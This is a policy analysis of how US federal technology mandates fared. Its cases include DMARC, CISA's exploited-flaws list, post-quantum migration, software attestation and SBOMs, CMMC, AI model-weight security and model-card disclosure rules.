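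Email authentication is a better test of the order because senders faced no comparable pressure in 2018; Google and Yahoo did not require DMARC from bulk senders until February 2024. The order was also easy to carry out and enforce. Agencies publish their DMARC policies in public records, so DHS could check every domain itself. The slow part was finding every outside service that legitimately sent email in an agency's name, since a strict policy would block any the agency missed.

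A scan can confirm that a domain has a DMARC policy, but not that other mail systems obey it. DMARC also does not protect against messages from a similar-looking domain registered by a criminal. For websites, a scan can show that the connection is encrypted, but not whether the site's software is secure.

### A public list of exploited flaws

Software companies disclose far more security flaws than any organisation can fix at once, and attackers use only a small fraction of them. In November 2021 CISA began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, and ordered civilian agencies to fix each one by a set date, usually within two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. Many private companies also use the list to decide what to fix first, partly because commercial scanning tools mark the listed flaws.

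Few mandates spread this way. A company benefits from CISA's list even if nobody else uses it, and the list is free to consult. CISA also adds to it continually, so rapid technical change does not make it obsolete.

It is harder to measure how much CISA's list of exploited flaws speeds up companies' repairs. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers are using it and a remedy exists, and companies would tend to repair such flaws sooner anyway, so comparing listed with unlisted flaws exaggerates the list's effect. It would be better to compare agencies with companies repairing the same flaw, or to compare repair rates just before and just after CISA lists it. Outside scans can often identify the software version on an internet-facing server, but they cannot detect laptops or internal systems, and they may miss a repair that leaves the version number unchanged.

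Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, describes an inspector general's finding that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in a binding directive on securing their cloud services. CISA had no power to compel them. Agencies did much better under the 2015 directive on critical flaws, which required different work. Part of the reason may be that DHS could check those repairs by scanning from outside, whereas cloud security settings are inside each agency's account.

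### Post-quantum encryption

A powerful enough quantum computer could break the methods computers now use to agree on encryption keys and sign data. No such machine exists yet, but an adversary could record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once one does. In August 2024 NIST published three standards designed to resist quantum computers, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures.

An executive order of June 22, 2026 requires agencies to use post-quantum methods in the most important civilian systems, for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. Two days later, Vought (2026) told agencies how to carry out the order in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, with plans due by the end of October. That month NIST issued a roadmap for turning its standards into migration plans,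 according to *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026).

GAO checked whether 24 agencies had listed their vulnerable systems, identified the money to replace them, and tested the new algorithms. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reports that none had fully done all three, and only one agency had fully done any of them. Most agencies' inventories left out some of their most important systems, partly because the agencies lacked experts and automated tools. One department had more than 4 million devices on its unclassified systems. GAO's audit ended in September 2025, so it doesn't cover how agencies responded to the 2026 deadlines.

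Adoption was much faster in web traffic. Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement for the sites it serves in 2022, and Chrome did so for desktop users in April 2024, four months before NIST finalized its standards. By late 2025, post-quantum key agreement protected more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare. Very few website owners or visitors had to do anything. The federal deadlines cannot have caused this, since they came later. But NIST's public competition had already identified the algorithm that both companies used in draft form, so the government helped coordinate the change without requiring it.

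The measured share overstates how much data is safe. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* covers only requests to Cloudflare's network and gives more weight to busy sites. It also covers only the visitor's connection to Cloudflare. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that Cloudflare may then open a separate connection to the website's own server, and that connection may use an older encryption method. Since September 2026, site owners have been able to check their own visitors' connections, as Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) describes. Adopting post-quantum signatures is a separate task that requires changes from certificate issuers as well as browsers and websites.

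In December 2026 Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Anthropic had just published new mathematics on the problems that underlie post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) concluded that the resulting attacks were impractical, because they would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Cloudflare sells security services and benefits from interest in them, but it now plans to finish at least three years before the federal deadlines.

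### When a few companies can switch everyone

The fastest changes came when a browser, internet provider or content delivery company could switch millions of users at once. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that the share of measured website hosts supporting both IPv4 and IPv6 rose from 41% to 54% between January 2022 and August 2026, and that researchers attributed the growth largely to providers' defaults. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann found that cloud customers adopted IPv6 more often when their provider made it easy.

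This is better evidence about defaults than about mandates, because the companies mostly acted for their own reasons and no federal order required them to switch everyone. DMARC shows that a mandate can be carried out quickly without an intermediary when the task is small and the government can check the result itself. A large provider is not enough if customers still have to change the settings, as with the cloud directive.

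Agencies could more often require suppliers to deliver products with the mandated feature on by default. That would have suited public websites in 2010 better than asking each agency to enable IPv6. It would have helped less with the 80% target, because no outside company could replace an agency's old internal software.

Most agencies get AI models from a few developers and cloud companies, which could turn on activity logs or access controls by default for every customer. Outsiders would find these settings harder to verify than a DMARC policy, so contracts would need to give auditors access. Even with these defaults, an agency would have to test, with its own data and staff, whether a model is suitable for a particular job, such as screening benefit claims.

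## Supplier security baselines: compliance records and their extension to AI

Agencies cannot see how a supplier writes its software or stores the documents it receives from the government, so they have set security baselines and mostly taken suppliers' word for compliance. In January 2026 OMB ended the requirement that suppliers attest to secure software development, and in July the Pentagon suspended outside assessments under CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program for contractors. By then Congress had ordered the Pentagon to write its AI security rules into CMMC.

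### A signature from every software supplier

In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to network management software made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded it, and the attackers then broke into at least nine federal agencies. An executive order of May 2021 required NIST to set out secure development practices and OMB to make agencies require them of software suppliers. NIST's catalogue, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), includes practices such as protecting the systems that turn source code into finished software.

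In September 2022, OMB memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain an attestation from the producer before using new software. CISA did not publish the standard attestation form until March 2024, so OMB postponed the deadlines to June of that year for critical software and September for the rest. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as an attempt to standardise how the government evaluated its software supply chain. On the form, the producer's chief executive or a delegate declared that the company built software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to vet outside components, tracked where code came from, and used automated tools to look for flaws. A company that could not attest to every practice could submit a plan to close the gaps.

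The form was a weak defence against the kind of attack that had prompted it. The attackers had entered SolarWinds' build system without the company noticing, and a company in that position could sign the form in good faith. In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stricter system in which suppliers would submit supporting evidence and CISA would check a sample. President Trump deleted those provisions that June, before the checks had begun, but kept the form. When OMB ended the requirement seven months later, the government did not know how many of the signed forms were accurate.

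OMB justified the repeal by condemning "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". It also argued that the policy had diverted agencies from writing requirements to suit their own risks, and had ignored insecure hardware. The argument for tailoring is reasonable, because a tax agency and a weather office face different attackers, and a single form may require too little of one and too much of the other. The requirement had also created some uncertainty for contractors, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

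Steven Lipner, who wrote the history of the Orange Book, replied for SAFECode, a software industry association. SAFECode had not found the form especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would already follow the practices and have records to prove it. The form required only a statement, not a document describing the company's process. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered too few of the SSDF's practices. It also valued having one form for the whole government. If each agency writes its own, suppliers will have to prepare a separate package for each agency, and agencies will have to use scarce expertise to write requirements.

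Neither side gave figures on costs, software flaws or break-ins. SAFECode represents companies with established security programmes, which can sign the form at little cost. A small supplier might have had to create such a programme first, although most of that cost comes from the practices rather than the form. OMB's two main criticisms are hard to apply to the same company. If a supplier could sign without changing anything, the form did little for security but was not much of a burden, whereas if signing was expensive because the supplier had to improve its practices, the form achieved some of what OMB wanted.

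Agencies may still require attestations and use the form after the repeal. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) predicts that each agency will develop its own requirements. Some suppliers may therefore keep signing the form for one agency while answering different questions for another.

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. Most software includes code that its maker took from elsewhere, and customers rarely know what that code is. In December 2021 developers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events inside programs, and organisations around the world had to find out which of their products contained it. An agency with an SBOM for every product could have searched those lists instead of asking its vendors or scanning its own systems.

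An SBOM does not show whether a flaw in a component is exploitable in the finished product, and it goes out of date when the vendor releases a new version. An agency also needs tools and staff to compare its SBOMs with newly disclosed flaws, because the vendor's work in producing them does not improve security if the agency only files them.

M-22-18 let agencies request an SBOM when they considered the software important enough but did not require one for every product, so the repeal changed less for SBOMs than for attestations. Agencies may still contract for the right to a current SBOM on request. Under OMB's memorandum, the SBOM for a cloud service should cover the system customers are actually using. Mayer Brown notes that agencies can also use CISA's framework for listing hardware components, which partly fills the gap OMB had complained about.

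The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes SBOMs compulsory for most software and connected devices sold in Europe. From December 2027 manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering at least a product's direct components, and give it to regulators on request, but they do not have to publish it. Since September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. An American company that sells the same program in Europe will need an SBOM whatever OMB decides, and an American agency could then request a copy at little extra cost. If SBOMs become routine after 2027, European regulation will probably be a bigger reason than American purchasing rules.

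### Outside assessors for defence contractors

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of weapon parts. Its contracts have required security measures for this information since 2016. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not applying these measures consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Congress then ordered the Pentagon to create a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity, which became CMMC.

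The first version of CMMC, published in 2020, had five levels, all of which relied on outside assessors. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defence supply base, objected to the cost and complexity. In November 2021 the Pentagon suspended its pilot projects and cut the scheme to three levels. It finished the main regulation in October 2024 and the rule that put CMMC into contracts in September 2025. The first phase, mostly self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025.

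| Level | Information the contractor holds | Security requirements | Who was to check | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year | No change |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | An outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise the contractor | The contractor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical sensitive information | The same 110 and 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years | Not required |

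The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The estimate excludes the cost of meeting the 15 or 110 security requirements, because contractors already had to meet them. Preparation can also be expensive. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessors, had to meet the 110 requirements itself, and its largest difficulties included paying an outside company to run its security, buying special government cloud licences, writing the required documents, and hiring someone to conduct a practice assessment.

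SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses to achieve compliance. How much of that cost is due to CMMC depends on what companies had already done. If a contractor ignored the 110 measures for years and then applied them because an assessor was coming, CMMC prompted the spending, but the contractor was already legally required to do the work. Some of the savings from suspending assessments may therefore come from contractors putting off security work they already owed.

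Assessors were scarce. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026 The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, and about 2,000 contractors had obtained a Level 2 certificate. That was less than 3% of the roughly 76,600 companies that the Pentagon, in its 2024 regulation, had expected to need one eventually. Renewing that many certificates every three years would require about 25,500 assessments a year. If 1,100 assessors worked in teams of three, each team would have to complete about 70 a year, or more than one a week.

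GAO had warned of this in March 2026. Pentagon officials told its auditors that they had no documented plan for a shortage because it was outside their control, and that they could waive assessments if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the whole programme. The government's own buyers were not ready either. The programme office wanted about 113,000 of them to take an introductory course within a year of the start, but by September 2025 only 267 had completed it. CMMC also uses the 2020 version of the NIST requirements, which NIST replaced in 2024, and officials thought that revising the training and examinations could take up to a year once new rules were final.

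The July suspension came about four months before outside assessments were due to become a common condition of contracts. The department gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme, according to its own news story, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026). The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This support is unsurprising, since many of the respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. CMMC was therefore still a self-assessment scheme under review at the end of 2026.

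The Cyber AB argues that assessor capacity was on course to be sufficient by the end of 2028. Its role depends on the scheme, but recent growth supports its claim, as the number of assessors had risen by roughly three-quarters in eight months. The pause could reverse that growth. People trained as assessors because the government had promised them work, and those who leave will be hard to attract back.

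### Why one ended and the other was cut back

The attestation rested on an OMB memorandum, which a later director could cancel with a two-page document. A planned purchasing regulation to write it into contracts never took effect. CMMC had an act of Congress and two completed regulations behind it, and the security duties it checks were in contracts before it existed. So the Pentagon could stop the outside assessments immediately, but contractors still had to protect its information. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, says it will also conduct some assessments itself.

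CMMC was also bipartisan. The first Trump administration created it and the Biden administration rewrote it, while the attestation was entirely a Biden policy. CMMC's sponsor was the customer whose secrets were at risk, whereas OMB was acting for agencies that had not all asked for the form.

Outside checks did not protect CMMC. The Pentagon suspended them, the program's most expensive part, and kept the cheaper self-assessments, the method that had failed in 2019. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, the Pentagon's request for comments asked companies about "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities". Six months earlier, OMB had rejected compulsory self-attestation for software companies as a distraction from security.

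A contractor that knowingly reports a false self-assessment score to the Pentagon may have to pay damages under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* says that the Justice Department still brings such cases and that the suspension may make accurate scores matter more. The Cyber AB counters that the same threat existed before CMMC and did not work.

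Neither scheme had much evidence of benefit, so evidence does not explain the difference. GAO judged the Pentagon's plans for CMMC without measuring whether certified companies suffered fewer break-ins, and OMB called the attestation unproven without showing that it had failed. Cost and politics mattered more to both decisions than fast technical change or vendor lock-in, which had little influence. The shortage of assessors also mattered for CMMC.

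### What scores and certificates leave out

In August 2026, contractors' self-assessment scores were at a record high, but contractors doubted their accuracy (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys from the same week, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, with similar findings. Both companies sell CMMC compliance products or services and benefit when contractors feel unprepared. But respondents had little reason to cast doubt on their own scores, so their admission deserves some weight.

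The Cyber AB gives a plausible reason for inflated scores. It admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the official one that followed. Employees who run a company's security have to report its faults to their superiors, who may blame them. An honest self-assessment is therefore hard to get even from a company that does not intend to deceive the government.

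An outside certificate is better evidence, but it describes a network only at the time of the assessment. The Cyber AB found that new equipment or cloud services could change its network afterward, and that keeping its records current took continual work. It also said that much of the paperwork added little security, and that the most useful measure was requiring a second proof of identity at login. Two companies can therefore spend the same amount on compliance and get quite different protection, depending on how much goes into documents.

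A simple comparison of break-ins at certified and uncertified contractors could mislead in both directions. Companies that volunteer for early assessment probably had better security to begin with. They may also report more break-ins, because the baseline requires them to keep and review the logs that reveal intrusions. A better test would use the assessments that the Pentagon still carries out. If it chose contractors at random and published the average gap between their own scores and its assessors' findings, the government would at least know how far to discount the scores it hasn't checked. Paying testers to attack a sample of networks would show whether those with high scores are harder to break into.

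Suspending a mandate does not necessarily stop companies from complying. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, in which most respondents already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. They may value the security, expect the requirement to return, or sell to larger contractors that insist on certification. Only the first reason would resemble diffusion. Redspin's respondents are also unlikely to be typical of small suppliers.

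### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies an AI model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker the developer should probably be able to stop |
|---|---|
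| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking organisation in a routine operation |
| SL5 | One of the most capable state organisations, with the theft as a top priority |

RAND recommended measures for each level, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and limiting how many employees can access them. It thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. The levels are defined by which attackers a company can keep out, so they are harder to check than CMMC's list of requirements. An assessor can see whether a company uses multifactor authentication, but testing whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service requires attacking it with comparable skill.

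Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The department must weigh costs against benefits in tailoring the requirements, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must then write the framework into its purchasing rules and CMMC, and that the framework will bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The AI rules therefore depend on CMMC, whose future is unsettled.

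CMMC's contract rule, in the Federal Register (2025), also exempts purchases made up solely of commercial off-the-shelf items. If the AI framework copied this exemption, a developer might avoid the baseline by selling the Pentagon the same product it sells to everyone else. Yet the weights of a popular commercial model may be as attractive to a thief as those of a military version.

Other proposals follow different precedents. According to Lawfare, another section of the 2026 act has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Like the government's advice on memory-safe languages, this guidance can be revised quickly, but companies can easily ignore it. State laws that require developers to publish their security practices are more like the software attestation, because they rely largely on the developer's own description.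 Anthropic's proposal for compulsory weight security resembles CMMC as its designers intended it, except that it would be imposed by a law that also covers developers that don't sell to the government.

Two proposals in Congress would collect evidence that both older schemes lacked. A Senate bill on frontier AI suppliers to the Pentagon, available on GovInfo, defines "covered incident" to include theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Officials could compare these reports with developers' certificates, although developers cannot report thefts they have not noticed.

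The shortage of assessors that stalled CMMC should be easier to avoid for frontier AI. The Cyber AB considers it infeasible for the Pentagon to inspect tens of thousands of contractors, but only a handful of companies hold the most capable models. CMMC's Level 3 assigned the most sensitive cases to government assessors. Similarly, a small public team could visit every frontier developer each year and test its defences by attacking them. The team would need some of the government's best security engineers, whom developers would be keen to hire.

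## AI model documentation: the record of required formats

Most of what customers and officials know about an AI model comes from documents its developer writes. The best known is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in a 2019 research paper. Developers adopted it voluntarily, and governments in the United States and Europe have since required their own versions. The most detailed American requirement, which covers health software, ends on December 28, 2026, after almost two years in effect.

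### A voluntary label

Mitchell and her colleagues wanted a model card to state the model's intended use, overall performance and limitations, and to give test results for separate groups of people, because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a face-recognition model makes errors on 2% of 900 photographs of younger people and 20% of 100 photographs of older people. Its overall error rate is only 3.8%, even though it is ten times as likely to make an error on a photograph of an older person.

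By early 2026, developers commonly published the results of pre-release tests in a model card or "system card", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Before the state laws, though, developers varied in whether they published a card, when they published it and what they put in it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Because model cards, like the programming language C, were widely used before most of the mandates, a mandate should be judged by whether it improved the documents or got someone to use them.

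### Thirty-one facts about a sepsis alert

ONC's certification scheme for health record software is voluntary for vendors, but nearly all hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review. From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and its training and test data. Others covered validation, performance and maintenance. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that vendors did not have to offer predictive tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge the tools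 for themselves. For example, a rural hospital could check whether the developer had trained a sepsis alert only on patients in large cities.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model card requirement. The proposal would eliminate 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria and revise seven more, including the one that contained the card, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited as reasons a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

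ONC's final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removed the model card but kept 20 criteria that ONC had planned to eliminate. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cut 14 criteria and revised seven. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as well short of the overhaul that ONC had first proposed.

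According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's essay, ONC wanted to remove the cards because clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose and approve software, and the essay adds that many of the algorithms fall outside the FDA's review.

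Even if ONC is right about clinicians, it may have removed information that specialists need. But the commenters do not show how often hospitals rejected a tool, or changed how they used one, because of its model card, which would be the best measure of the card requirement's value. The savings from removing the cards are also uncertain, because the $1.55 billion the department expects to save is for the whole rule (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

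Vendor resistance is hard to assess. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, was pleased that ONC had accepted several of its recommendations, but its statement does not mention model cards.

A little evidence suggests that the format spread. *ONC HTI-1*, part of an online guide, reports that several large academic medical centres adopted it for AI tools they had built themselves. It attributes the adoption to the rule, so the centres were at least partly complying. If they keep using the format after December 28, that will be better evidence that it spread. Other hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, but each will have to negotiate for them.

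### What other governments require

M-26-04, OMB's memorandum on buying language models, does not prescribe a standard form for the documents that agencies must obtain, so a supplier can hand over the model card it has already published. This saves suppliers work, but an agency comparing two models may find that their cards report different tests. The executive order behind the memorandum also directs agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data.

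The European Union specifies the fields in much more detail. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's design, size, licence, training data, computing power and energy use. Some fields are for regulators, who receive them only on request, and others are for companies that build products on the model. Developers do not have to publish the form. It has no field for test results, which developers of the most powerful models report under a separate chapter of the code.

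Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the form. Companies that did not sign still have to meet the Act's documentation duties in some other way. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

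California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. With each new model, a developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every quarter. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with a stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Lawmakers dropped that bill's annual independent audits, reduced what developers had to disclose about testing, and capped penalties at $1 million per violation.

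New York's RAISE Act was initially stricter than California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the version before the governor in October 2025 banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which SB 53 did not. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cautions that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on whom such laws should cover.

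| Contents | 2019 proposal | Health software rule | OMB memorandum | EU form | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Yes, and uses to avoid | Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Left to the supplier's card | Yes, including how the developer obtained it | No |
| Test results | Yes, for separate groups | Yes | Left to the supplier's card | No | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, from large developers |
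| Known limits | Yes | Yes | Left to the supplier's card | Restrictions on use | Restrictions on use |
| Computing power and energy | No | No | Left to the supplier's card | Yes | No |
| Intended reader | Anyone | Users of the software | The agency buying the model | Regulators and companies building on the model | The public |

The formats overlap most on intended use, the easiest field to fill in. No single document meets all the requirements. A developer could complete the entire European form without giving a hospital or an agency any test scores.

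### How good the documents are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a yearly study, scored companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Stanford University (2025) reports that the 13 companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top.

The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the researchers included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time and revised the indicators. The new companies do not explain the drops in Meta's score from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, but the new indicators might explain part of them. Mistral had signed the European code, and Meta had refused. Because the European form is not public, a developer can complete it without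 improving its score. The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline for the state laws but does not measure their effect.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% covered unsuitable uses, and about 20% discussed interpretability, or how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards and found example code in 17, but a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12.

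A complete card can still be wrong. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 models and found only a weak link between how thorough a model's card was and how well the model performed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research showing a significant gap between developers' performance claims and what independent users experienced. Scoring cards for completeness could make this worse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common way to present test results, warns that developers might offer a high completeness score as proof of rigorous testing.

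Two policy reviews in autumn 2026 supported the state laws because governments could learn from them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma: regulating early may entrench bad policy, but regulating late may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose evidence that officials can check and use in later rules. The report, a guide to implementing the law, advises California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives the confidential reports. The American Enterprise Institute's review calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments for collecting documents depend on the documents being accurate enough to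 learn from.

### Trade secrets

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* argues that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. The transparency index partly supports this, since companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, the subjects rivals would most like to know about. The state laws let developers redact sensitive material, and ZwillGen, a law firm, expects companies' lawyers to decide which parts of the companies' protocols and test results can safely be withheld.

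Fear of lawsuits may matter as much as fear of competitors. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a developer may rationally ignore a disclosure rule with weak penalties if complying would expose it to larger penalties under copyright or privacy law. If a company had trained a model on pirated books, for example, listing them would give the authors' lawyers evidence.

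Secrecy does not explain the missing warnings. A developer reveals nothing valuable to a rival by warning against using its model to calculate drug doses. Secrecy also doesn't easily explain why some companies score five times as high as others, since all of them have competitors. The Hugging Face cards are a less direct test of this explanation, because many of the models they describe are already open to inspection and their developers have fewer technical secrets to protect.

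### Fields chosen too early

A government that fixes a form too early may require the wrong information for years. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges this risk in its own format, which reflects research that relies too heavily on English-language work and the largest models. The transparency index had to replace some of its indicators after two years, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. The 2019 card was designed when most models did one narrow task, such as spotting a smile in a photograph. It has no section on the tools an AI agent can control or on how a developer uses a model internally before release.

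Obsolete fields so far explain little of the weakness in existing documents. Developers on Hugging Face could write whatever they liked and still left out the limitations. ONC removed a very detailed list of fields, but it cited cost, lack of use and overlap with other regulators, not a poor choice of fields. Obsolete fields are mainly a risk for the European form, the most specific one still in force.

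### Documents without a reader

A better explanation for the missing warnings is that few readers demand them. Programmers who download a model need code to run it, and nearly all the popular cards in *Learning From the Best* provide some. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more transparent. On questions about how they build their models, these four companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine. Business customers often have purchasing and legal staff who ask for documents. But four companies are a small sample, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

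Someone also has to act on the information in the documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) agrees that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but considers the incentive to mislead weak because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use later. That record deters false statements more than vague ones, which may never be provably wrong.

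Medicare's pilot of AI for approving treatments in advance shows what a reader with authority can find. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then reviewed the requests and reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved, raising the approval rate to 84%. These figures came from using the AI on real requests, so a vendor's description of its model could not have supplied them.

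### One format or several

A common format would make models easier to compare and help regulators share information. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) proposes a machine-readable card so that officials in different countries can compare the systems they have examined. A common format could also save developers work, because they could write one core document for every government and add only the extra details each law requires. Software could fill in much of the form, but people would need to check its answers. In early use, the Configurator's language model sometimes put a system in the wrong sector or described the affected groups too vaguely.

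Developers also have an interest in uniformity. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that the three state laws share requirements and should be the basis for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's plan would write the state rules into federal law and then override the states. That would lower costs, but no state could try a better format if the national one omitted something important. States could reduce duplication while keeping that freedom. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

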